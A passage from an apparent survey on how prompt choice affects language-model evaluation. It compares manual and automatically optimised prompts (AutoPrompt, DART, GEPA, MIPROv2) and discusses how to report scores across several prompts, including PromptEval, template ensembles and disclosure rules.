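| SST-2 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Null prompts score on average 2.2 points below manual prompts with RoBERTa and 4.2 points below with ALBERT. They win on half of the datasets with RoBERTa, but lose by 14 points on RTE and 20 on BoolQ with ALBERT, so calling them "competitive" is fair for only some tasks. The comparison may be unfair to null prompts, though, because Logan and colleagues put the slot and the inputs in an arbitrary order, whereas earlier teams may have tuned the manual prompts. The order would have been easy to tune, since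 accuracy on the small development set explained 79% of the variation in test accuracy between orders on MNLI.

Null templates with randomly drawn label words involve no human design, but they still beat ordinary fine-tuning significantly on three tasks with RoBERTa and five with ALBERT. Part of the gain that papers report over ordinary fine-tuning therefore comes from reusing the model's word-prediction layer, so an automatic method may beat ordinary fine-tuning even if the prompt it finds is useless.

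When the model's weights stay frozen, the prompt's wording matters more but is harder to learn from a few examples. Logan and colleagues tested AutoPrompt, which uses gradients to pick a string of tokens, and two versions of prompt tuning, which learns vectors in place of words. On average, these methods did worse than manual prompts, and on CB they scored as much as 40 points below prompt-based fine-tuning.

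### Manual prompts picked from a handful

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Prompting*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on six datasets with 8, 16, 100 or 1,000 examples per class to compare manual prompts, AutoPrompt, DART and ordinary fine-tuning. DART starts from a manual prompt and turns its template and label words into trainable vectors. Manual prompts scored best in 13 of the 24 settings, DART in eight, ordinary fine-tuning in three and AutoPrompt in none.

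Eleven of the 13 wins for manual prompts are on QNLI and the two MNLI test sets, where the model judges a pair of sentences. On film reviews, spam and hateful tweets, manual prompts won two of 12 settings and DART won seven. With eight film reviews per class, DART led 88.0% to 77.6%.

AutoPrompt chose its label words from the few training examples, and on sentence pairs they were mostly meaningless. With 16 examples per class on MNLI, it picked *OWN*, *hypocritical* and *examiner*. On film reviews it picked *worthless* and *Kom*, and it found *worse* and *Excellent* only with 1,000 examples per class. Earlier sections showed that training has difficulty overcoming poor label words, so they may account for much of AutoPrompt's poor performance.

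The manual side had its own advantage. For each dataset, Zhou and colleagues compared four to six manual prompts with 16 examples per class and kept the best for every other setting. The winners' scores are identical to the manual scores in the main results, so the choice apparently rested on the reported test scores. The test sets have thousands of examples, which keeps the selection bias small. The tuning advantage is another matter:

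| Dataset, 16 examples per class | Best manual prompt | Average manual candidate | AutoPrompt | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (accuracy) | 74.1 | 64.1 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched genres (accuracy) | 60.2 | 56.4 | 35.6 | 59.4 |
| Hateful tweets (F1) | 46.7 | 40.9 | 42.5 | 37.2 |

On QNLI, even the average manual candidate beats both automatic methods. On MNLI, the best manual prompt leads DART by 0.8 points, but the average one trails it by 3. On the tweets, the average candidate trails AutoPrompt. DART may also have gained from the choice of prompt, if it started from the winning one. The conclusion that automation doesn't consistently beat simple manual prompts still holds. However, only three of the 13 wins out of 24 can be checked here, and at least two of those depend on which manual prompt was chosen.

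### Comparing label words

A narrower version of the problem arises in work on verbalisers, because new label words still need a template. Gao and colleagues addressed this in their label-word search by keeping the manual template and changing only the words. The searched words did better than manual ones on TREC (87.0% against 84.8%) and MRPC, and worse on SST-2 and SNLI. With the template fixed, the comparison depends only on the words and how well they fit the template. The fit tends to favour the manual words, since a person chose the template with them in mind.

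The alternative is to run every method on several templates and average, as Wei, Mo and colleagues did. The two designs can disagree. With invented accuracies:

| Template | Manual label words (%) | Learned label words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 82 |
| 2 | 80 | 81 |
| 3 | 78 | 80 |
| 4 | 70 | 79 |
| Average | 78.0 | 80.5 |

The manual words score 2 points higher if the paper fixes template 1 or lets each side report its best template, but the learned words score 2.5 points higher when averaged over templates. The first result matters to someone with enough labels to find template 1, and the second to someone without them. The main danger is mixing the two rules. On AG's News with one example per class, a rival who compared a best run with the mean from Wei, Mo and colleagues could have gained 8 points from the mismatch alone.

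### Instructions written by a language model

Most current methods have a language model write the instruction and leave the label words unchanged. APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) shows a model some solved examples, asks it for instructions that would produce those answers, scores the candidates on validation data and keeps the best. MIPROv2 searches over combinations of instructions and demonstrations, using the scores so far to decide which combination to try next. GEPA has a strong model read the task model's failures and rewrite the prompt. It maintains a pool of candidates that do well on different examples, so it can keep a prompt with a useful idea even if its average score is mediocre.

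Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report some of the large gains that make automatic prompt methods attractive. At the bank Nubank, they used GEPA, with GPT-5.1 rewriting the prompts, to produce prompts that GPT-4.1-mini could use to judge customer-support conversations. The baselines were a short hand-written starter prompt and a rule that always predicts the most common class.

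| What the prompt judges | Labelled examples | Commonest class (%) | Starter prompt (%) | Optimised prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51.1 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Verification of customer input | 90 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| Card-delivery data check | 816 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 73.0 |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1 | 74.0 | 76.9 |

The data check improved by 15 points, far more than noise would explain on a test set of about 245 conversations. But the starter prompt was only 1.5 points better than ignoring the conversation and always choosing the most common label, and on customer input it was worse than that baseline. In the two cases where the starter prompt worked, GEPA added 4.2 and 2.9 points. The 4.2-point gain is doubtful because the same paper describes GPT-4.1-mini as giving every reissue conversation the same label under the starter prompt, which doesn't fit an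 accuracy of 77.8% on balanced data. The apparent 20-point gain on customer input comes from a test set of 27 conversations, on which the optimised prompt got three more right than the baseline.

GEPA also had better information, because it received written explanations from the three analysts who labelled each conversation. A person who rewrote the starter prompt after reading a few dozen of these explanations might have recovered much of the gain. Gupta and colleagues didn't try this, so their result shows how much GEPA can improve a prompt that nobody has worked on.

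### Strong models often have nothing to gain

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, compared optimised and unoptimised prompts on the same day, because the scores of models behind a paid API drift. They tested four families of optimiser on qwen3.8-flash, a strong reasoning model: GEPA, ESPO (which groups rewrites by strategy), and two that alter parts of a structured prompt. None gave a significant gain. On a financial-analysis task, the plain prompt scored 66.7 out of 100, a manual prompt scored 66.9, and GEPA gained 0.2 points, while repeated runs of the same prompt differed by up to 0.7. One structured search did much worse, with three of its five runs ending near 13.

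These searches were so small that they might well have missed a modest gain. They usually had five development, eight validation and 20 final examples and a budget of eight. A test on 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, is more convincing. Five approaches scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA rejected every rewrite in 28 rounds.

The exception was gpt-6, which GEPA raised from 70.4 to 84.4 on the financial task. Yang and Li found that the new prompt contained parts of the scoring rubric, which GEPA had reconstructed from the feedback on failures. Removing that passage lowered the score by 3.5 points. The other 10.5 points of the gain came from clearer instructions about the calculation and the accounting terms. So a strong model can still gain when the task has conventions that the original prompt didn't mention.

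Other recent studies also found mixed results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku, three times each. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the unoptimised prompt. Yet on one task all six methods improved on it, by up to 6.8 points. If all 18 runs on that task gained, about two-thirds of the runs on the other three tasks scored below the unoptimised prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), no method improved GPT-5.6's average score on chess puzzles, while some weaker models gained enough to change their ranking.

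Even an apparent gain may come only from picking the luckiest of many prompts. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines pools of optimised prompts and scores each by its accuracy on the worst-served group of examples, with both classes weighted equally. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected by chance for the best of 36. Thirty-one of the prompts clearly changed accuracy on the weaker class, 14 upwards and 17 downwards, but mostly by trading errors on one class for errors on the other. On MultiNLI, the best gain was 2.7 times what chance would give, so some prompts there probably did help.

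### Which edits go with gains

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked at single revisions instead of finished prompts. They collected 2,095 consecutive revisions by MIPROv2 on 11 benchmarks and five models, and recorded how accuracy changed at each step. To compare like with like, they weighted the revisions by how likely such an edit was, given the model, the dataset and the state of the prompt before it. Four associations survived a correction for the number of tests:

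| Edit | Type of task | Change in accuracy, compared with revisions without the edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reminders such as "make sure to" | School mathematics | −10.3 |
| Asking for brevity or simplicity | Logic | −8.3 |
| Adding redundant or irrelevant material | Step-by-step symbol tasks | −6.0 |
| Asking the model to monitor its reasoning | Step-by-step symbol tasks | +6.2 |

The result for mathematics is the least reliable. Models already averaged 97% there, so almost any edit could only lower the score. The loss was 27.7 points on one of the two datasets and 1.9 on the other, before weighting. Causation could also run the other way, because optimisers tend to add reminders after a prompt has failed. Gong and Wen call these results associations, not causal effects, which seems right.

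The correlation between a task's headroom (one minus its starting accuracy) and the gain from a revision was only 0.05, so a low score isn't enough to make optimisation worthwhile. Yang and Li argue that rewriting can fix a low score when the prompt fails to convey the format and rules, but not when the model lacks the knowledge or the output gets cut off. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, all six approaches scored equally badly.

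PUPA, a task in which the model must consult an outside system without leaking a user's private details, fits the third case. Mitra and Mahmud saw their largest gain on it, 26.3 points with GPT-4.1 mini. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, raised the same model's score from 80.8 to 94.1 with a prompt consisting mainly of one short rule about what to redact. GEPA's prompt was about four times as long, full of exceptions from its training examples, and scored 90.1. On the hearsay task, by contrast, Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser gained a single correct answer while changing the outcome on 13 to 17 of the 49 test examples, so it introduced almost as many mistakes as it fixed.

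### What each side spent

The opening ledger can now take real entries. The labels here include the training examples, and also any test labels that guided the choice of prompt:

| Comparison | Side | Prompts tried | Labels seen | Model runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, RTE | Manual | 1 | 64 | 9 fine-tunings per draw | 69.1 |
| Gao and colleagues, RTE | Template search | about 100 | 64 | about 100 fine-tunings per draw | 73.9 |
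| Zhou and colleagues, QNLI | Manual | 6 | 64, plus 5,463 test labels | at least 30 fine-tunings | 74.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, QNLI | AutoPrompt | 1 searched prompt | 64 | at least 5 fine-tunings, plus the search | 53.4 |
| Gupta and colleagues, data check | Manual | 1 | none reported | none reported | 58.1 |
| Gupta and colleagues, data check | GEPA | not reported | about 570, with explanations | about 500 iterations | 73.0 |

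Only Gao and colleagues gave both methods the same labeled examples, and they found the smallest difference. Of the other two comparisons, one favored automatic prompts and the other favored hand-written ones, and in each the method with many more labeled examples did better. Three cases are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the arithmetic at the start of this section.

Differences in search cost also make automatic methods harder to compare, and Chen tested how much of their success search cost explains. Chen's control method is essentially APE. A model writes prompts from randomly drawn examples, and the method keeps the one that scores best on validation data, without learning from failures. One comparison was with StablePrompt, which trains the prompt writer by reinforcement learning. On six classification tasks, StablePrompt averaged 76.7 at $5.96 per run, and the control averaged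 77.1 at $1.93. Training did help by about 2 points on open-ended tasks and on general-knowledge questions.

The other comparison covered six tasks with GPT-4.1-mini. The unoptimised prompt averaged 50.2, MIPROv2 reached 56.9, and GEPA and the control both reached 61.1. GEPA used 3,936 model runs per task on average and cost $11.34, while the control used 1,761 and cost $7.70. Running the unoptimised prompt cost $0.43. Although their averages tied, GEPA led the control by 6 points on HotpotQA, where the model must combine several documents to answer a question, and the control led by 5 on HoVer, a fact-checking task.

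On HoVer, the control scored 45.7 with a budget of 620 runs, four points behind GEPA, which had used 7,051. With 7,068 runs, the control scored 54.7. Chen raised the budget because the first result was weak and included only the second score in the average, which gave the control a tuning advantage. With the first score, the control would have averaged 59.6 and lost to GEPA.

Zehle, Heiß and colleagues (2025), in *promptolution*, instead limited every optimiser to a million tokens and used the average of three unoptimised prompts as the baseline. This makes the optimisers comparable with each other, but the baseline still includes no search for a better hand-written prompt. Such a search could raise the baseline, since in their own example two similar instructions for GSM8K's mathematics problems scored 37.6% and 53.8% with Llama 3.3 70B.

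More search doesn't always produce a better prompt. In Chen's experiments on LiveBench-Math, tripling the runs from 620 to 1,860 raised validation accuracy but lowered accuracy on held-out problems, leaving the two 21 points apart on one model and 13.5 on the other. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the selected prompt scored 96.7% on validation and 51.5% on the test. The run counts imply about 20 candidates and 30 validation examples, and luck in choosing the best of 20 would explain at most about 17 points of that 45-point gap. The rest suggests that the validation examples were easier than the test, and more search on the same examples could not have revealed this.

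## How should results be reported when several prompts were tried?

A researcher who has run all five PET prompts for RTE could accurately report the best score (80%), the mean (67.2%), the median (63%) or the worst (61%). The mean and the median estimate what a person would get from writing one sensible prompt. The worst score matters to someone who can't control the wording, for instance because users type their own instructions. The best score is roughly what a developer can reach with enough labelled data to find the good prompt. Much of the disagreement about which score to report comes from having different readers in mind.

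### One fixed prompt for everyone

The simplest rule is to give every model and method the same prompt. Cho and Inoue (2025) argue for this in *StaICC* by collecting the accuracies that five papers reported for GPT2-XL on AG News with plain in-context learning, which ranged from 31.7% to 65.6%. Researchers can't compare a new method with figures that vary this much, so they keep rerunning each other's baselines. StaICC is a toolkit that fixes the template, the label words, the demonstrations and their order for ten classification datasets, so two teams that run the same model give it identical inputs.

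Results still depend on the prompt, and the toolkit has only fixed one choice. If that choice happens to suit one method, the method will win in every paper that uses the toolkit. Cho and Inoue concede that finding the most generalisable template is an ill-defined task, since good templates don't carry over between models. They settled on the simplest templates that work and checked, on 29 models, that larger models score higher. That check shows that the templates can separate a small model from a much larger one, but not that they are fair to two methods three points apart.

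A benchmark's own prompt can also make models look better than they are. Mizrahi and colleagues ran four OpenAI models on the LMentry word tasks, and in 72.5% of cases the original instruction scored higher than the estimated average over paraphrases. For davinci, an early GPT-3 model, the advantage averaged 21 points. Perhaps the benchmark's designers had polished their instructions, or the instructions had appeared in the models' training data.

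A fixed prompt is probably fine for tracking one model through its training, since the same quirks apply at each step. But scores vary widely across prompts, so the score from one prompt is only a rough estimate of how well the model will do for someone else.

### The mean and the spread

Mizrahi and colleagues would rather have researchers run a set of paraphrases and summarise the scores in a way that suits the reader. Write ε_i for a model's accuracy with paraphrase i, out of k paraphrases. Their three summaries are

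$$\text{MaxP} = \max_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad \text{AvgP} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \varepsilon_i, \qquad \text{CPS} = \text{MaxP}\cdot\big[1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP})\big]$$

MaxP is for a developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product. AvgP is proposed as the standard figure for model developers to publish. CPS, the combined performance score, is for someone choosing a model for many applications, where both the best score and consistency across prompts matter. The bracketed term in CPS, called saturation, equals 1 when every paraphrase scores the same.

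Falcon-Instruct 7B scored 0.74 on a rhyming task with its best paraphrase but averaged 0.17. Its saturation, which is 1 minus the gap between those scores, is 0.43, and its CPS, the best score times saturation, is 0.32. A model that scored 0.50 with every paraphrase would have a CPS of 0.50 and rank higher, which seems right when consistency across paraphrases matters. But CPS can fall when someone finds a better prompt. A model with an average of 0.50 and a best score of 0.80 has a CPS of 0.56. If a new paraphrase scores 0.90 and the average hardly moves, CPS drops to 0.54. This happens once the best score is more than halfway from the average to 1. Reporting the best score (MaxP) and the average (AvgP) separately avoids this problem and takes one more column.

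Making a set of paraphrases takes little work. Only about 10% of GPT-3.5's paraphrases were faulty on LMentry and 16% on BIG-bench Hard. Keeping the faulty ones hardly changed the ranking of the models on any of the three summaries (Kendall's tau was 0.95 or higher, excluding one task with an apparent error in its scoring script).

It is harder to say what the set of prompts represents. The mean over 240 machine-written paraphrases describes a user who picks one at random, which no real user does. A developer who would have found the 0.74 prompt in an afternoon can fairly object that 0.17 gives little information about the model.

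Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, narrow the set to changes that happen in ordinary use. They wrote system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's text) such as "be concise" or "output only the option letter", and ran 13 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model they report the mean μ over the prompts and the standard deviation σ, plus a grade from AAA to BBB that depends on σ alone. Four of the models show what the two numbers add:

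| Model | Grade | Mean, all benchmarks (%) | σ, all benchmarks | Mean, MMLU-Pro (%) | σ, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | AAA | 81.9 | 1.2 | 81.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | AAA | 59.1 | 1.3 | 62.2 | 2.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | AA | 66.8 | 1.5 | 69.1 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | BBB | 67.3 | 2.6 | 68.6 | 11.1 |

GLM-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would look about equal on a leaderboard, but on MMLU-Pro one of them varies three times as much as the other across prompts. Song and colleagues suggest that people who build long chains of model calls should choose for low standard deviation (σ) first and a high mean second. This rule picks Qwen3-32B over Flash-Lite, which is a poor choice on the overall figures. If scores are normally distributed, Flash-Lite scores 62.9% with a 5th-percentile prompt, while Qwen3-32B scores only 61.3% with a 95th-percentile prompt. On MMLU-Pro alone the rule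 is sound, because a 5th-percentile prompt gives Flash-Lite about 50% and Qwen3-32B about 57%. Whether the rule helps therefore depends on which benchmark is closer to the intended task.

The grades are weaker evidence than the numbers they are based on. They are quartiles among the 13 models, so adding a few steadier models would downgrade the rest. Each model answered each question only once per system prompt, so some of σ is ordinary randomness in the answers.

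### Estimating the spread from few runs

The usual argument against running many prompts is the compute required. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so testing 100 templates would take 1.4 million runs per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which works subject by subject and estimates the distribution of scores over the 100 templates from about 28,000 runs, as many as it takes to test two templates in full.

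The program begins by spreading the runs evenly. At each step it takes the template with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with a question that has also had few. A typical MMLU subject has about 250 questions, so 500 runs give each of 100 templates five questions and each question two templates.

Five questions are too few to score a template directly. If all 100 templates had a true accuracy of 70%, their scores on five questions each would have a standard deviation of about 20 points and would range from about 20% to 100%. Plain averages therefore exaggerate the spread between templates, which is the quantity under study.

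PromptEval instead fits a model of the answers, borrowed from educational testing:

$$P(\text{template } i \text{ gets question } j \text{ right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

θ_i is the quality of template i and β_j is the difficulty of question j. Failing on two very hard questions lowers a template's estimated quality only a little, because other templates failed on them too. In the better versions, θ_i is a function of the template's features, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning, so that the results for one template also inform the estimates for similar ones.

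The program then fills in the missing answers. If a template got four of its five questions right, and the fitted model predicts an average of 70% on the other 245, the estimated score is

$$0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.70 = 0.702$$

The last step is to sort the 100 estimated scores and read off the quantiles. Maia Polo and colleagues take the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could reach, and the 5th percentile as what someone with little experience writing prompts might get.

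On data from MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMentry, even the simplest version did much better than plain averages. As few as 200 runs per task were usually enough for an accurate median. The extreme quantiles needed more, including the low extreme, which matters most to a cautious user. The formula also assumes that a good template raises the odds of success on every question by the same factor. Sadrieh's measurements, described earlier, suggest that this is often wrong, because on many datasets the best template changes from one input to the next. These effects partly cancel in an average over questions, so the estimated scores may still be good even where the predictions for single answers are not.

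Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates in full on 15 open models. Within a single MMLU subject, most models' scores had an average spread of around 10 points across templates. When scores were averaged over all 57 subjects, the spread was small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. One template may therefore be enough to identify the leading model on MMLU as a whole.

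### The best prompt for each model

Sadjoli and colleagues propose optimising the prompt for each model, with the same search, before comparing models. They reason that developers tune the prompt for the model they put into a product, so a comparison with one shared prompt ranks combinations of model and prompt that nobody will deploy. In their experiments, each model's instruction went through 24 rounds of revision, and the program kept a revision only if it scored higher on the first 100 validation examples. When they optimised the demonstrations too, they allowed each model up to 200 training and 300 validation examples.

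Giving each model the same search budget doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. GPT-4o guided every search, so a model that responds best to wording GPT-4o wouldn't suggest is at a disadvantage. One search for Model A on MMLU produced no new prompts, and the researchers left that result out.

Publishing a best score takes more labelled data than publishing a mean, because the winning prompt needs a fresh test set. Mizrahi and colleagues, who recommend MaxP for developers, also recommend a fresh test set. The search need not run every prompt on every example. For the OpenAI models, they tried every paraphrase on ten examples, the best 100 on ten more, and the best ten on the rest. With 175 paraphrases and 100 examples, that is 3,550 runs instead of 17,500.

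Another worry is that the best prompt may be fragile, so that a small later edit undoes the gain. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, put this into the search itself. Their program scores a prompt by

$$J = 0.5 \times \text{accuracy} - 0.5 \times \text{flip rate}$$

where the flip rate is the share of predictions that change when a language model paraphrases the prompt. With invented numbers, a prompt with 90% accuracy and a 20% flip rate gets 0.35, and one with 87% and 8% gets 0.395, so the search keeps the second. On tasks that involved reading medical records, the extra term lowered flip rates, sometimes at a modest cost in accuracy. The tasks had at most 200 examples each, too few to measure a modest cost with much precision. Still, a flip rate beside the best score would tell a developer something that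 the score alone leaves out.

### Averaging the predictions

The remaining option is to use all the prompts at once and report a single score for the combination. Voronov and colleagues call this a *template ensemble*. For each test input:

1. Draw several templates at random (they used five) and put the demonstrations and the input into each.
2. Run the model once per template and turn the label-word scores into class probabilities.
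3. Average the probabilities for each class over the templates.
4. Predict the class with the highest average.

Suppose that three templates give a favourable review a probability of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.95 of being positive. The average is 0.60, so the ensemble correctly labels the review positive, whereas a majority vote would label it negative. Voronov and colleagues found that voting did badly on tasks with many classes. The drawback of averaging is that a confidently wrong template also has a large effect on the result, and ensembles of fewer than four templates sometimes did worse when they included a bad one. Gains usually levelled off at four or five templates.

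These are their results on SST-2 with two demonstrations and plain scoring, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Model | One template (%) | Five templates averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 79 (17) | 85 (9) |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 (14) | 95 (1) |
| Falcon 1B | 65 (17) | 74 (7) |
| Falcon 7B | 77 (16) | 81 (0) |
| Falcon 40B | 79 (17) | 93 (1) |

The ensembles vary less than a typical single template and are more accurate. Five templates are not always enough for stable results, since Llama 2 13B's ensembles still varied by 9 points. The standard deviations are rough because they come from only five random draws.

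An evaluator who has already run five prompts to get a mean can save the probabilities and compute the ensemble's score without more runs. A user who wants the ensemble's 95%, however, has to run the model five times for every input, and that figure overstates how well the same model does with one prompt. This ensemble also needs the class probabilities, so voting may be the only option with a chat model that returns only text.

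### What evaluation suites did in 2025 and 2026

Most large suites used one fixed prompt. Sadjoli and colleagues describe using a single static template for all models as the shared limitation of current frameworks, including BIG-bench and LM Eval Harness. Stanford's HELM lets users define and save their own templates for each category of task, and LLMeBench and Unitxt can generate template variations automatically. None of these frameworks tunes the prompt for each model as part of the evaluation. Song and colleagues found in 2026 that leaderboards usually gave one score per benchmark, or a few prompt settings at most, and rarely published the variation between prompts beside the mean.

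Some smaller benchmarks now report results across several prompts. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, runs several prompts per task and adopts Mizrahi and colleagues' average and combined scores. It also averages each prompt's scores over all the models, which shows whether a prompt is hard for all of them or only for some.

### What to disclose

Whichever number a paper prints, readers need to know how the researchers arrived at it. Perez, Kiela and Cho ended *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* with four rules for few-shot work:

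- Report every prompt and setting you considered, and how you chose between them.
- Count validation examples in the number of examples the method used, including any that guided the training objective or the model's design.
- Once you have settled on a method, go straight to the test set. Say how many times you ran the test, ideally once, and leave validation scores for any extra comparisons afterwards.
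- Don't take over settings that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark's validation data. Tune them again on the few examples you have.

They admit that the rules are strict. The last rule is the hardest to keep, because it excludes most of the well-known manual prompts, and a researcher can't easily forget a prompt that worked in another paper. They suggest that benchmarks could enforce the rules by releasing a few labelled examples and keeping a large test set private.

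Yauney and Mimno ask for only two numbers: the size of the validation set and how many prompts the researchers scored on it. These fit on one line of a paper and are enough for a reader to calculate the maximum random baseline. They also suggest that researchers use the baseline before publication, and wait to run their best prompt on the test set if it doesn't beat the baseline on validation data.

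Fang and colleagues recommend that researchers who label text with a language model divide their human-labelled data into three parts. Researchers use 10 to 20% to explore, and may read the errors and rewrite prompts as often as they like. They use 40 to 60% to choose from a fixed list of finished prompts, and stop editing once they have seen the scores. They use the last 20 to 30% to measure the accuracy they publish. If the model's answers vary from run to run, they should repeat the runs and average the results.

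The guide's example shows why the parts must stay separate. The task was to rate how specific students' study goals were. On ten conversations, the first prompt agreed poorly with the experts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.222 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). After several rounds of reading the errors and rewriting the prompt, alpha reached 0.894. Under the guide's scheme, the final score is an exploration result, and the paper rightly doesn't present it as an estimate for new conversations.

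Splitting the labeled examples three ways takes a few hundred of them. With 500, for example, 75 might be used to explore prompts, 275 to choose among them and 150 to compute the final score. At 85% accuracy, that score would have a standard error of 2.9 points. With 32 labeled examples, the same proportions would leave about five for exploring.

### One experiment, reported twice

Suppose that a researcher compares two methods, A and B, on the same model with 16 demonstrations each, and tries the same five prompts with both on 400 validation examples. All the numbers are invented:

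| Prompt | Method A (%) | Method B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 87 |
| 2 | 84 | 88 |
| 3 | 74 | 86 |
| 4 | 91 | 89 |
| 5 | 86 | 90 |

The short version of the paper has this results table:

| Method | 16-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A | 91 |
| B | 90 |

From this a reader can conclude that A reached 91% once, under some prompt, on some data. Most readers will conclude that A is slightly better. The longer version comes from the same experiment plus one run of each winning prompt on 1,000 new examples:

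| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | 5 | 5 |
| Validation examples | 400 | 400 |
| Labels used in total | 416 | 416 |
| Mean over prompts (%) | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Range over prompts (%) | 74–91 | 86–90 |
| Chosen prompt, validation (%) | 91 | 90 |
| Chosen prompt, fresh test (%) | 88.6 | 89.0 |

A's lead disappears on the fresh test, where the methods are 0.4 points apart and each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the experiment can't show which is better once both have a tuned prompt. Without tuning, B is 5 points better on average, and its worst prompt matches or beats four of A's five. A developer with 400 labels could use either method, but one with no labels would do better with B, even though the short table suggests A.

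The label count also changes the claim, because both results are tuned few-shot and used 416 labels, not 16. The range needs some care too, because if the five prompts are a fair sample of what people would write, a sixth would have a one-in-three chance of scoring outside it.
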